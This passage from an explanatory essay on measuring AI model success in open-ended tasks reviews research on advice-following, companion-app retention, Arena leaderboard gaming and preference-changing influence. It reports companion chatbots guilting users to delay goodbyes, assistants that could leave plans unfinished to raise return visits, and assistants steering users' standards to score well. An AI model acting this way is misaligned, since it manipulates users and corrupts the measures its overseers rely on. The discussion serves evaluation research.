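The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score and measured how it changed. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups had done slightly worse than the hobby group, by 0.09 on this score (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). At follow-up the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. An evaluator who measured only whether people followed the advice would have seen a clear advantage for the advice groups, even though their well-being was no better than the hobby group's.

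People who followed advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. The researchers could not assign people to follow advice, and people ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow it and to feel better anyway.

One result is more encouraging for reuse as a measure, because behaviour and benefit rose together. When the model had access to personal information, the share of people following its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. Their well-being at follow-up was slightly higher than with unpersonalised advice, but still no better than with the hobby conversation.

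Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of what they had done, who may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred AI advice to human advice, but neither changed how they divided the money. A donation is very different from a health problem, so this result doesn't refute the 75.6% figure, but it is a good reason to record actions where possible.

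The trial also lacked a group that had no conversation, so it can't show whether talking to the chatbot was better than nothing. General well-being may be too broad a measure for some advice. Help with a CV could be worth having even if it doesn't make anyone measurably happier within three weeks.

### A year on Character.AI

Some people return to a chatbot for much longer than three weeks. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. A second survey, on average 12 months later, reached 439 of them. Of these, 331 were still using chatbots and 108 had stopped.

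People who used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to continue using it (odds ratio 1.95). Using it mainly for companionship, or confiding in it more, did not reliably predict continued use.

People who kept up more intensive use reported slightly lower well-being at the second survey, even after the researchers adjusted for their well-being at the first. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained most of the association. Measuring success by retention would count all 331 continuing users as successes.

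Only 37.1% of the original sample answered the second survey, mostly because 59.5% were no longer active on Prolific, the site used to recruit them. Those who answered had started with lower well-being and less intensive use than the rest, so the panel lost many of its heaviest users.

The researchers used a *Heckman correction*, which estimates how likely each person was to answer the second survey and adjusts the later results accordingly. It can't remove bias from causes that nobody measured. For example, if some people left both Prolific and Character.AI because their lives had become busier and happier, they would be missing from the later results.

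Even if no one had dropped out, the study could not have established that continued use lowers well-being. It did not assign people to keep using the app, and the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time. Lonely people may have turned to the app more. The participants had also already used the app for over a month, many of them for company rather than for help with a task. The panel does show that people can keep returning to a chatbot for a year without reporting any gain in well-being from it.

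### Daily, weekly or monthly returns

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

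This is roughly what Kleinberg and colleagues' model implies, since it puts more weight on the decision to visit than on the length of the visit. But the first test assumes that people came with a specific goal, which is often untrue of open tasks. The second depends heavily on how often people need help. Someone who plans one long holiday a year has no reason to come back the next day, however good the plan was.

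Return visits also matter commercially. OpenAI said that people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe long-term. This gives the company a reason to interpret return visits favourably, though it doesn't make the measure wrong. In the same statement, OpenAI announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. If it showed the reminders to a random half of users, it could run the test with these suggested breaks.

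### Delaying the goodbye

Companion apps provide the clearest evidence of chatbots gaming a behavioural measure. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then send a farewell, and collected 200 replies from each app.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies.

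The researchers then tested whether these replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, after which people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. On average, those who received an ordinary goodbye stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing first, people stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.60 more messages. That is almost 16 times as many messages, although the paper's summary gives the largest increase as 14 times. All five manipulative replies they tested kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye.

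People stayed because a manipulative reply hinted at one more thing and made them curious, or because other manipulative replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they expected to enjoy the conversation. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite.

In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app and criticise it to others. A developer tracking session length would therefore see an improvement, even though return visits might eventually decline. But this experiment recorded what people said they would do, so the long-term harm to the apps is less certain than the longer sessions.

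An assistant for open tasks could use gentler versions of the same trick. It could finish a holiday plan by mentioning "one more idea for the third week", or leave small gaps so that the user has to come back. It could also make many easy suggestions to raise the share of people who act on its advice. Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice after conversations that contained more of it, although the experiment did not vary the amount directly. These tactics are guesses about what training on reuse might encourage, and some would be innocent, since the idea for the third week may be a good one.

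### Ninety returned to X and sixty to Y

In the invented study, 90% of X's users and 60% of Y's return to their assistant within 30 days of their first conversation. The standard error of the 30-point gap is about 6 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also far larger than the differences in satisfaction, endorsement and regret. The return data cover every user in the study.

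People may have returned to X more often because they found it more useful, or because its plans needed more work. Two weeks after the conversation, 45 of X's users and 30 of Y's did not stand by their plans. If all of them went back to make changes, they would account for half of the returns in each group and half of the gap between the groups.

Y's users may also have stayed away because they had a good plan and needed nothing else. Or they may have found it tiring to compare three sketches and taken their next task to a different assistant, which would count against Y. X could have attracted extra visits by ending each conversation with an unfinished idea, and some of its users may have got into the habit of chatting with it in the evenings.

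To distinguish these explanations, the researchers need to know why people returned and what the others did instead. They could read the later conversations, with permission, and ask everyone whether they had another open-ended task during the 30 days. Suppose they sort the returning users by their main reason and get these results:

| Main reason for returning | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a new task | 30 | 40 |
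| Repairing the original plan | 45 | 15 |
| No particular task | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 60 |

Suppose also that 50 people in each group had a new task. Then 60% of those in X's group brought it to X, while 80% of those in Y's group brought it to Y. Y is now ahead, but with so few people the 20-point gap is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 38 points. If most of the 20 people who had a new task but didn't take it to X had used another assistant, that would be stronger evidence against X than if they had managed happily on their own.

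The new tasks also need checking, because X may have prompted some of them. If 12 of X's 30 new tasks were about sailing, and X had suggested sailing first, those visits show that people took up the suggestion. Following the same people through several tasks would show whether they keep sailing once X stops mentioning it. The researchers could also turn off reminders and unfinished endings for a random half of X's users. If visits with no particular task fell sharply while visits with new tasks held steady, those features had been adding visits without bringing in more work that people wanted done.

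## Comparison with outputs the user did not get

Return visits are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows what X's users would have done with a different plan, or with no plan. A *counterfactual comparison* judges an output against what the user would have had instead. It suits tasks without a target because a user who can't say what she wants can often say which of two plans she prefers. Her answer depends on the alternative, and researchers can choose among three types of alternative.

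In the simplest comparison, the user sees two drafts at the same point in a conversation and picks one. Because the same person judges both, it doesn't matter whether she is a generous rater. However, her choice reveals little about the conversation that led to the drafts.

Researchers can also ask what plan the user would have made after a different conversation. One person can't have two first conversations about planning the same month, so researchers have to randomly assign people to different conversations and compare the groups. But the groups then judge their plans after different experiences.

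The last baseline is not using an assistant at all. She might have planned the month alone, asked her sister, or not planned it. Comparing two assistants leaves this out. Suppose X's users rate their months 5 out of 10 and Y's users rate theirs 6. If similar people who planned alone would have said 7, Y did better than X, but both made things worse. If they would have said 3, X is well worth using even though Y did better.

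### From votes to scores

In a *pairwise comparison*, a person sees two outputs and says which is better. The formula for reward models given earlier is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It can also turn many of these judgments into a ranking.

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a quiet week by the sea (A) to a sailing course (B), and 60 of another 100 prefer the sailing course to a city tour (C). The gap between the scores in each pair is ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. A is therefore about 0.81 above C, and

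P(A over C) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.81) ≈ 0.69.

The model predicts that 69 people in 100 would choose the quiet week over the city tour, although nobody has compared them.

Bradley-Terry scores are useful when there are too many options to test every pair. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that ranking models by their share of wins would reward those that happened to face weak opponents. Bradley-Terry scores take the opponents' strength into account.

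The prediction fails if people's choices form a cycle, because no three scores can reproduce votes in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores also don't show how strongly people disagree. If half the voters badly want a quiet week and the other half badly want to sail, the two plans get equal scores, as they would if everyone had chosen at random.

### The gap between the best option and the one taken

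*Shortfall regret* is the value of the best available option minus the value of the one chosen. If three plans are worth 9, 7 and 6 to a participant and she chooses the one worth 7, her shortfall regret is 2. She may still feel no regret, for example because she never heard about the better plan.

For a series of decisions, the calculation has to include what each step makes possible later. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, define the regret of taking action *a* in situation *s* as

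regret(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a).

V\* is the value of doing the best thing from now on. Q\* is the value of taking this action first and doing the best thing afterwards. In one example, a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains 1 for picking up a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. A detour for a coin can put the vehicle ahead on points so far and still be a mistake, because the vehicle will then need extra moves to reach its destination.

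The definition assumes that one stable scale of value applies to every option, before and after the choice. Suppose a participant would have valued a quiet month at 7 and a sailing month at 4 before talking to the assistant. The conversation leads her to choose sailing, and she now values the quiet month at 6 and the sailing month at 9. Choosing to sail has a shortfall of 3 on her first scale and none on her second, on which the quiet month would have had a shortfall of 3. Both calculations are correct, and the definition contains no rule for choosing a scale.

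### Preferences as regret against imagined alternatives

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, propose reading preference data as evidence of regret. Developers usually treat the preferred answer as the one with the higher reward. But a person judging unfinished work, the paper argues, imagines how it is likely to continue and compares it with what the writer could have done instead. The proposed method, RePO, therefore gives each step a regret:

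regret = value of the best course from here − value of this step, continued as the model that produced it would continue.

It then puts regret into the Bradley-Terry formula with the sign reversed, so that people tend to prefer the step with less of it:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret(B) − regret(A))).

Suppose the best essay the writer could get is worth 10. A rough but personal opening would probably lead to an essay worth 9, and a polished but impersonal one to an essay worth 7. Their regrets are 1 and 3, so the writer prefers the rough opening with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or 88%. A model that scored only the words of each opening might have predicted a preference for the polished one.

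In this example, the prediction depends only on the essay each opening is likely to lead to. Both openings answer the same request, so the best essay's value of 10 appears in both regrets and cancels out.

The experiments on RePO tested it as a way to train models. The researchers never asked anyone which alternatives they had in mind, and instead estimated regret from the probabilities that language models assign to text. They trained small models on about 16,000 synthetic preference pairs and used other AI models as judges. With the smaller of two models, RePO won 36.6% of comparisons on one benchmark after an adjustment for length, compared with 23.9% for DPO, a standard method, and 34.7% for KTO, which needs only a good-or-bad label for each output. On another benchmark, KTO led RePO by 30.4% to 27.1%.

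RePO also assumes that the standard for judging value stays the same. The essay writer learned to want a restrained tone by rejecting two drafts, so at the first turn the value of "the best course from here" depended on a preference the writer might not have had yet.

### Changing the answers by changing the question

Some evidence from people suggests that regret describes their comparisons well, and that researchers can change whether regret or points earned fits better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the scoring rules of the vehicle game, showed them pairs of short paths and asked which they preferred. They then tried to make the choices follow either the points earned on each path or the regret of each path.

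| Change | People per group | Choices moved towards points earned | Choices moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the relevant number beside each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate the number | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly | Not reliably |

In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" One group instead saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with an element of chance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people weigh where the vehicle ended up. The only reliable shift was an unintended one towards regret. They suspect that the training on regret didn't carry over to a new game because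 it tired people out. Untrained people in that experiment still followed regret more closely than trained people followed points.

Most of these groups were very small, and driving a vehicle round a grid is very different from planning a summer. The researchers present the changes as a tool for developers, who could use them to make people's answers fit the formula instead of looking for another formula. They say the changes affect how people express their preferences but not the preferences themselves. This is plausible in a game where the rules fix what each path is worth. An open task has no such rules, and asking "Which draft is more polished?" instead of "Which draft sounds more like you?" might change what the writer looks for in every later draft.

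### Two dictionaries and three subscriptions

The number of options on view matters as well. In 1996 the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with between $10 and $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some people saw both and others saw only one, and they said on average that they would pay:

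| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Both seen together (*joint evaluation*) | $19 | $27 |
| One seen alone (*separate evaluation*) | $24 | $20 |

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. With the two books side by side, the number of entries becomes easy to judge and outweighs the cover.

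A satisfaction score for a single plan is a separate evaluation and an Arena vote is a joint one, so they can disagree even when everybody answers honestly. Joint evaluation helps when it reveals a difference that will matter later, but misleads if the difference matters only during the comparison. A dictionary's extra entries would matter to a music student every time she looked something up, whether or not she had noticed them in the shop. But a participant comparing two itineraries might choose the one with 14 activities over the one with 11, when she would never have missed the other three over the following month.

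A third option can also change how people choose between the other two. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely offered 100 students subscriptions to *The Economist*: online for $59, print for $125, or both for $125. Nobody chose print alone, 16 chose online and 84 chose both. When he removed the print-only offer and asked another group, 68 chose online and 32 chose both. The print-only offer was a *decoy*. A decoy is clearly worse than one alternative but not the other, and it makes the first alternative look more attractive. The marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated this *decoy effect* in 1982.

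If each option had its own fixed score, as in the Bradley-Terry model, an offer nobody wanted could not have reversed the result. But in 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that this decoy effect mostly appeared when people compared numbers such as prices and quality ratings, and usually faded when they saw pictures or tasted the products. Decoys might therefore affect a user's choice from a table of plans with costs and travel times, but not a choice among three drafts of an essay.

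### Weak rivals, long answers

An assistant that supplies the alternatives can make its own output look better by choosing poor ones. For example, Y could steer its users towards the sailing plan by showing them a similar course that costs more and has worse boats. To prevent this, researchers can take the alternatives from another assistant, or from a pool fixed in advance, and compare each plan with several of them.

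Style is a subtler problem. Voters may choose a longer answer, or one with more headings and lists, because it looks more thorough. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Chatbot Arena, dealt with this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula. For one feature, the adjusted version is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + c × d)),

where *d* is the difference between the two answers in that feature and *c* is a weight estimated from the votes. If long answers win more often than the models' scores would predict, *c* rises and the models get less credit for length. LMSYS used the length of the response and its numbers of headings and lists. The ranking changed as a result, according to LMArena, as the site was later called.

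Adjusting for style makes sense for factual questions, where padding is easy to recognise, but it can also penalise a model whose answers are longer because they contain more. LMSYS acknowledges that deciding which influences are distorting is partly a matter of interpretation. Most of what was wrong with the essay writer's first draft was its style, so the adjustment would leave most of the draft's faults out of the comparison.

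### Picking the best of 27

Developers can also game a comparison by entering it many times and publishing the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and withhold the scores. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

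In early April one of those models, Maverick, reached second place. Users were puzzled because it didn't seem that good to them. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report, the reason may have been that the version on the leaderboard was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one available to users. This problem is separate from private testing, since a developer could test 27 versions and release the one that won, or test a single version and release a different one.

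Private testing inflates scores because every score contains some luck, and a developer who publishes only the highest of several tends to publish a lucky one. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models in between. On Arena's scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, a 17-point gap corresponds to winning about 52% of votes. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

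Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error on the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer can exploit that noise by choosing the higher score. The margins were about 20 points either way. If these were 95% intervals and the errors were independent, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues used simulations to estimate it, and report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the simulated gain depends on how widely the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. The smaller figure seems more realistic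 for pure luck, at least once a model has thousands of votes. When the versions really differ, choosing the winner also finds a model that voters like more, and the gain can last.

Arena's operators see nothing wrong with that, and The Decoder quotes them as saying that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is a fair point if the answers that win votes from the site's visitors would also help someone with a month to plan. Singh and colleagues doubt that they would. In one experiment, they trained a model on data that was 70% Arena conversations. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena points out that an AI model judges Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would have responded.

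Some of the rules have changed since. In September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began marking scores from private testing as "preliminary" until enough people had voted after the model's release. This reduces the part of the gain that comes from luck. To have a score listed at an early release on the site, a developer must also confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs. But Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several anonymous versions, see the results privately and withdraw versions before testing ends. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published.

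Arena has also added measures that don't need new votes. Since June 2026 it has ranked models on longer tasks partly by users' behaviour, such as downloading files or asking for another attempt. In July it began ranking models with reward models based on past votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. These reward models score new outputs using preferences that people formed while looking at older ones.

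### Votes in the middle of a conversation

Most Arena votes concern the first answers in a conversation, where earlier replies can't have influenced the voter. In 2025 the site began letting people continue the conversation after a vote with a new pair of models, both of which received the winning answer as context. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds, but that the drop was smaller when the previous winner had also been a Gemini model. The pattern was mixed for OpenAI's models.

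Arena provided clearer evidence in 2026, when it turned a tenth of ordinary single-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Models did better when they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term to its formula to remove this advantage.

The advantage could mean that people had come to judge answers by the style they had been reading. It could also arise because models from one organisation continue each other's work more smoothly, or because people who had picked a model for a chat already liked its style. Arena's correction makes sense for a general ranking, because a model shouldn't gain from which model came before it, but it removes the very effect that someone studying how conversations form preferences would want to measure.

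### When each group rates the other's plans

Random assignment can control for people's existing preference for one style. In an *exchange design*, researchers randomly assign people to conversations, then have each group judge both its own results and the other group's.

Suppose they do this with the two hundred participants two weeks after the conversations. Each person rates two plans out of 10: her own, and one that someone with a similar budget and similar dates took from the other assistant. The researchers put both in the same format, remove any sign of which assistant wrote them, and show them one at a time in random order. Everyone answers, and the average ratings are:

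| | X plans | Y plans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's users | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Y's users | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Average | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Anyone who looked only at people's ratings of their own plans would conclude that Y wins by 9 to 8. But across both groups each kind of plan averages 7, so Y's plans have no overall advantage. Y's users rate plans one point higher on average, whichever assistant wrote them, and each group rates the kind of plan it was led to three points above the other kind. Starting from the overall average of 7, these two effects reproduce the whole table:

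- X's users on X plans: 7 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 8
- X's users on Y plans: 7 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 5
- Y's users on X plans: 7 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 6
- Y's users on Y plans: 7 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 9

The simplest explanation for the one-point difference is that Y's users have become more generous raters, although they gave the lower scores on the day of the conversation. The table would look the same if neither group was more generous and the two conversations had affected people's tastes unequally. The researchers could check by asking everyone to rate something neither assistant wrote, such as a holiday from a travel agent's brochure. If Y's users rated that a point higher too, generosity would be the better explanation.

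The three-point preference also has several possible causes. A participant's own plan fits details she gave the assistant, she may like it more because she has already accepted it, and she may prefer the kind of plan her assistant writes. To separate the first two causes from the last, researchers could have her rate a third plan that her assistant wrote for someone else in similar circumstances. If X's users gave such plans a 7, one of the three points would come from the plan being their own, and the other two from preferring X's kind of plan.

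Vote totals would not show any of this. If each person's ratings matched her group's average and she voted for the plan she rated higher, each kind of plan would get 100 votes, and the Bradley-Terry model would score them equally. The tie depends on the groups being the same size. If 150 people had talked to X and 50 to Y, X plans would average 7.5 and Y plans 6, even though the plans and each group's opinions of them had not changed. A popular assistant could therefore win a public comparison because it had shaped the tastes of more of the judges.

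The exchange can still produce a clear winner. Suppose X's users had rated X plans 6 and Y plans 8, while Y's users had rated X plans 5 and Y plans 9. Even the people who formed their preferences in conversation with X would then prefer Y's plans, so the researchers could recommend those plans without deciding which group was the better judge. In the actual ratings, each group prefers its own assistant's plans. The researchers can measure how strong that preference is, but to name a winner they would need a reason to trust one group's standard over the other's.

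## When the assistant shapes the standard it is judged by

If X's users prefer X's plans and Y's users prefer Y's, researchers have to decide whose standard to trust. The same problem arises with a single person if a conversation changes what she wants. Suppose a participant called Ruth values a quiet month at 6 out of 10 and a month of courses at 3 before she talks to the assistant. If the assistant persuades her to take the courses, she will value the quiet month at 2 and the courses at 9.

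Suppose it does persuade her. She rates the conversation 5 out of 5. Two weeks later she reads the facts about her plan and stands by it. After the month she has no regrets, returns to the assistant for help with a second course, and prefers her own plan to a quiet one when researchers show her both. Doing well on all five measures would normally be strong evidence of success, but here the persuasion alone could explain every result.

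### Succeeding by moving the standard

The worry about Ruth extends to any task without a target:

1. An output succeeds if it meets the standard the user holds when she judges it.
2. The assistant influences that standard.
3. Some standards are easier for the assistant to meet than others.
4. So the assistant can succeed by moving the user's standard towards something it can easily supply.

The first step doesn't hold for the fixed parts of a task, such as Ruth's budget. Someone could also reject the first step entirely and say that certain months are better for Ruth whatever she comes to think of them. Researchers would then need a measure that doesn't rely on her judgment. The well-being questionnaires in the UK advice trial came closer, but people answer those by their own standards too.

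The sycophancy experiments somewhat support the second step, but they shifted people's judgments about a quarrel. Nobody has measured how far an assistant can shift what people want from a free month. The second step may also be false for a particular user. If Ruth already wanted to take courses without realising it, the assistant only helped her recognise that wish, but her scores would look the same as if it had created the wish.

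The third step is hard to dispute, because an assistant with a catalogue of courses can plan a month of courses more easily than a month with Ruth's relatives.

It follows only that an assistant can score well by changing the standards users judge it by. This can happen without developers intending it, because training on users' reactions may reward changing what people want. Some changes are welcome, as when a good writing teacher changes her students' standards. High scores are therefore ambiguous, though not worthless.

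All five measures have this problem because they rely on judgments or choices made after the assistant has influenced the user. Waiting before measuring helps if the influence fades, and telling the user the facts helps if the influence worked through false beliefs. Neither helps if Ruth's new preference is stable and she has her facts right. Outside raters could judge her plan by a standard the assistant hasn't influenced, but that standard wouldn't be hers. An analyst calculating shortfall regret must choose between her old scale and her new one.

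### A model in which preferences change

In a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of repeated decisions, each action changes the state of the world, with some element of chance, and earns a reward under a fixed rule. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the rule change. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP) includes the person's state of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates events. Each step works like this:

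1. The world is in state *s* and the person is in state of mind θ.
2. The assistant takes action *a*.
3. The world moves to state *s′* and the person to state of mind θ′, with probabilities that depend on *s*, θ and *a*.
4. Every state of mind the person could have gives the step its own score, R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*).

Before adding up the scores, a developer has to choose whose scores to use. Three obvious candidates are:

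| Judge | What the assistant tries to maximise |
|---|---|
| Initial self | The sum of R_θ₀ over all steps, where θ₀ is her state of mind at the start |
| Current self | The sum of R_θₜ, where θₜ is her state of mind at each step |
| Final self | The sum of R_θ_H over all steps, where θ_H is her state of mind at the end |

In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone, which returns him to his usual self. Bob usually scores conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10, but as a believer he scores them at 100 and −100. Bob initially wants the system to leave him alone. If Bob scores each round as he is at the start of that round, three rounds of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while three rounds of being left alone score only 30, so the system should convert him. If Bob scores everything as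 he is at the end, the system should convert him even for one round.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result, which puts the moving-standard argument in mathematical form. It covers simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the second state allows a higher average score than the assistant could ever achieve during the first, an assistant that serves the current self will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

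Making the assistant plan less far ahead is only a partial remedy. It removes the incentive to spend ten turns shaping the user's taste, but some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for instance, gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that looks ahead will avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to judging by the final self, because people rate a response after reading it. Endorsement and regret surveys also rely on the final self, but at later dates. Kanwal and Tran rely on it too, since they require that a person approve of the interaction according to their final preferences.

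Judging by the initial self's standard instead doesn't solve the problem. If Bob began as a believer, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he changed his mind. The initial self can also demand a harmful change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. In the essay case, the initial self would have accepted the formal first draft, and the writer would never have found the right tone.

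The scores alone can't show which judge to trust. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would be glad of once she had more energy. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, so they must be relying on something the scores leave out.

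### At least as good as doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that avoids choosing a judge. It permits a way of acting, π, only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every state of mind θ the person could reach.

EU_θ is the expected total score according to state of mind θ. If several ways of acting pass, the assistant must choose one that no other passing option beats. One option beats another if it is better for at least one self and at least as good for all the others.

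Suppose Ruth would have a quiet month if the assistant left her alone. The rule then compares these values:

| | Left alone: quiet month | Persuaded: month of courses |
|---|---|---|
| Initial self | 6 | 3 |
| Persuaded self | 2 | 9 |

Her initial self rates being left alone 3 points above the courses, and her persuaded self rates the courses 7 points above being left alone. The rule rejects the persuasion because one self objects, however much the other gains.

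This has the advantage of never comparing the numbers a person gives before persuasion with those she gives after it. A developer who says that persuasion raises Ruth's value from 6 to 9 assumes that a point means the same to her before and after, but she may simply have started giving higher numbers.

The rule can also permit some help. Suppose the assistant suggests a quiet month with one weekend course, which her initial self values at 7 and her persuaded self at 4. Both prefer it to being left alone, so the rule allows it. But the rule covers every state of mind she could reach, and a long conversation could lead her to many. If the assistant could also have convinced her that any course would spoil a restful month, that self would rather be left alone, and the rule would forbid the suggestion.

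Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably often recommend inaction. Inaction always passes, since it is as good as itself, and in the Bob and Diana examples nothing else does. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is the rule's main weakness, but add that if only inaction passes, developers should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system. That advice is reasonable for a system that spreads conspiracy theories but too strict for one that suggests holidays.

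It is also unclear what inaction means when Ruth has asked for help. The assistant could refuse, in which case she might ask her sister or another assistant. It could give her a plain list of activities, but the order might influence her too. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example, and describe this choice as somewhat arbitrary.

The rule gives even less guidance if Ruth had no earlier preference. Suppose she began by valuing both months at 5. If only her initial and persuaded selves count, the rule allows the assistant to persuade her to take the courses, because her initial self doesn't mind and her persuaded self is delighted. But the assistant could instead have taught her to love quiet months. If that possible self also counts, the rule forbids the persuasion, because that self would object to the courses. The rule then protects the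 quiet month only because it was the default, although Ruth never chose it.

### Four philosophical positions

The philosopher Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from Aesop's fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Elster called preferences *adaptive* when people come to want something less because they can't have it, through a process they neither choose nor notice. He distinguished this from learning, as when the fox tastes the grapes and dislikes them, and from deliberately training oneself to want less.

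An assistant that plans sailing trips badly could produce sour grapes by leaving sailing out or making it sound tedious, and its users might still be satisfied with their walking holidays. Elster's concern was how a preference arises, so it applies even to someone who had never thought of sailing and, unlike the fox, has no earlier wish to give up. Researchers can ask whether she likes walking only because the assistant offered little else. Her contentment was probably adaptive if she switches to sailing as soon as she sees a good sailing plan, but probably not if she has tried both and still prefers walking.

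L. A. Paul writes about changes that people can't assess in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it and also changes their core preferences or goals. Her main example is parenthood. Paul (2019) gives a fictional version in which Dracula invites you to become a vampire, and you can't know what that is like until you are one. Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become.

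On this view, Ruth's initial score of 3 for the courses may be only a guess, so her initial self has less authority than it seemed. If she had no earlier preference, she could still decide whether she wanted to find out what they were like. An assistant that promised she would love the courses would be claiming knowledge that neither of them had. But the desire for discovery doesn't help her choose between two new experiences, because both would reveal something.

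A month of courses is probably not transformative in Paul's strict sense, though. Many philosophers doubt that even parenthood is entirely unknowable beforehand, since people can learn from similar experiences and others' reports. Ruth can take a trial lesson or ask people who have done the course. Paul's account applies better to an assistant helping someone decide whether to have a child or change religion.

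Agnes Callard argues that people can work towards values they don't yet hold, which she calls *aspiration*. Someone who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what a connoisseur tastes, but an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" of its value gives them a reason to begin. Such provisional reasons, which Callard calls *proleptic*, make it rational to start learning before understanding what the learning is for.

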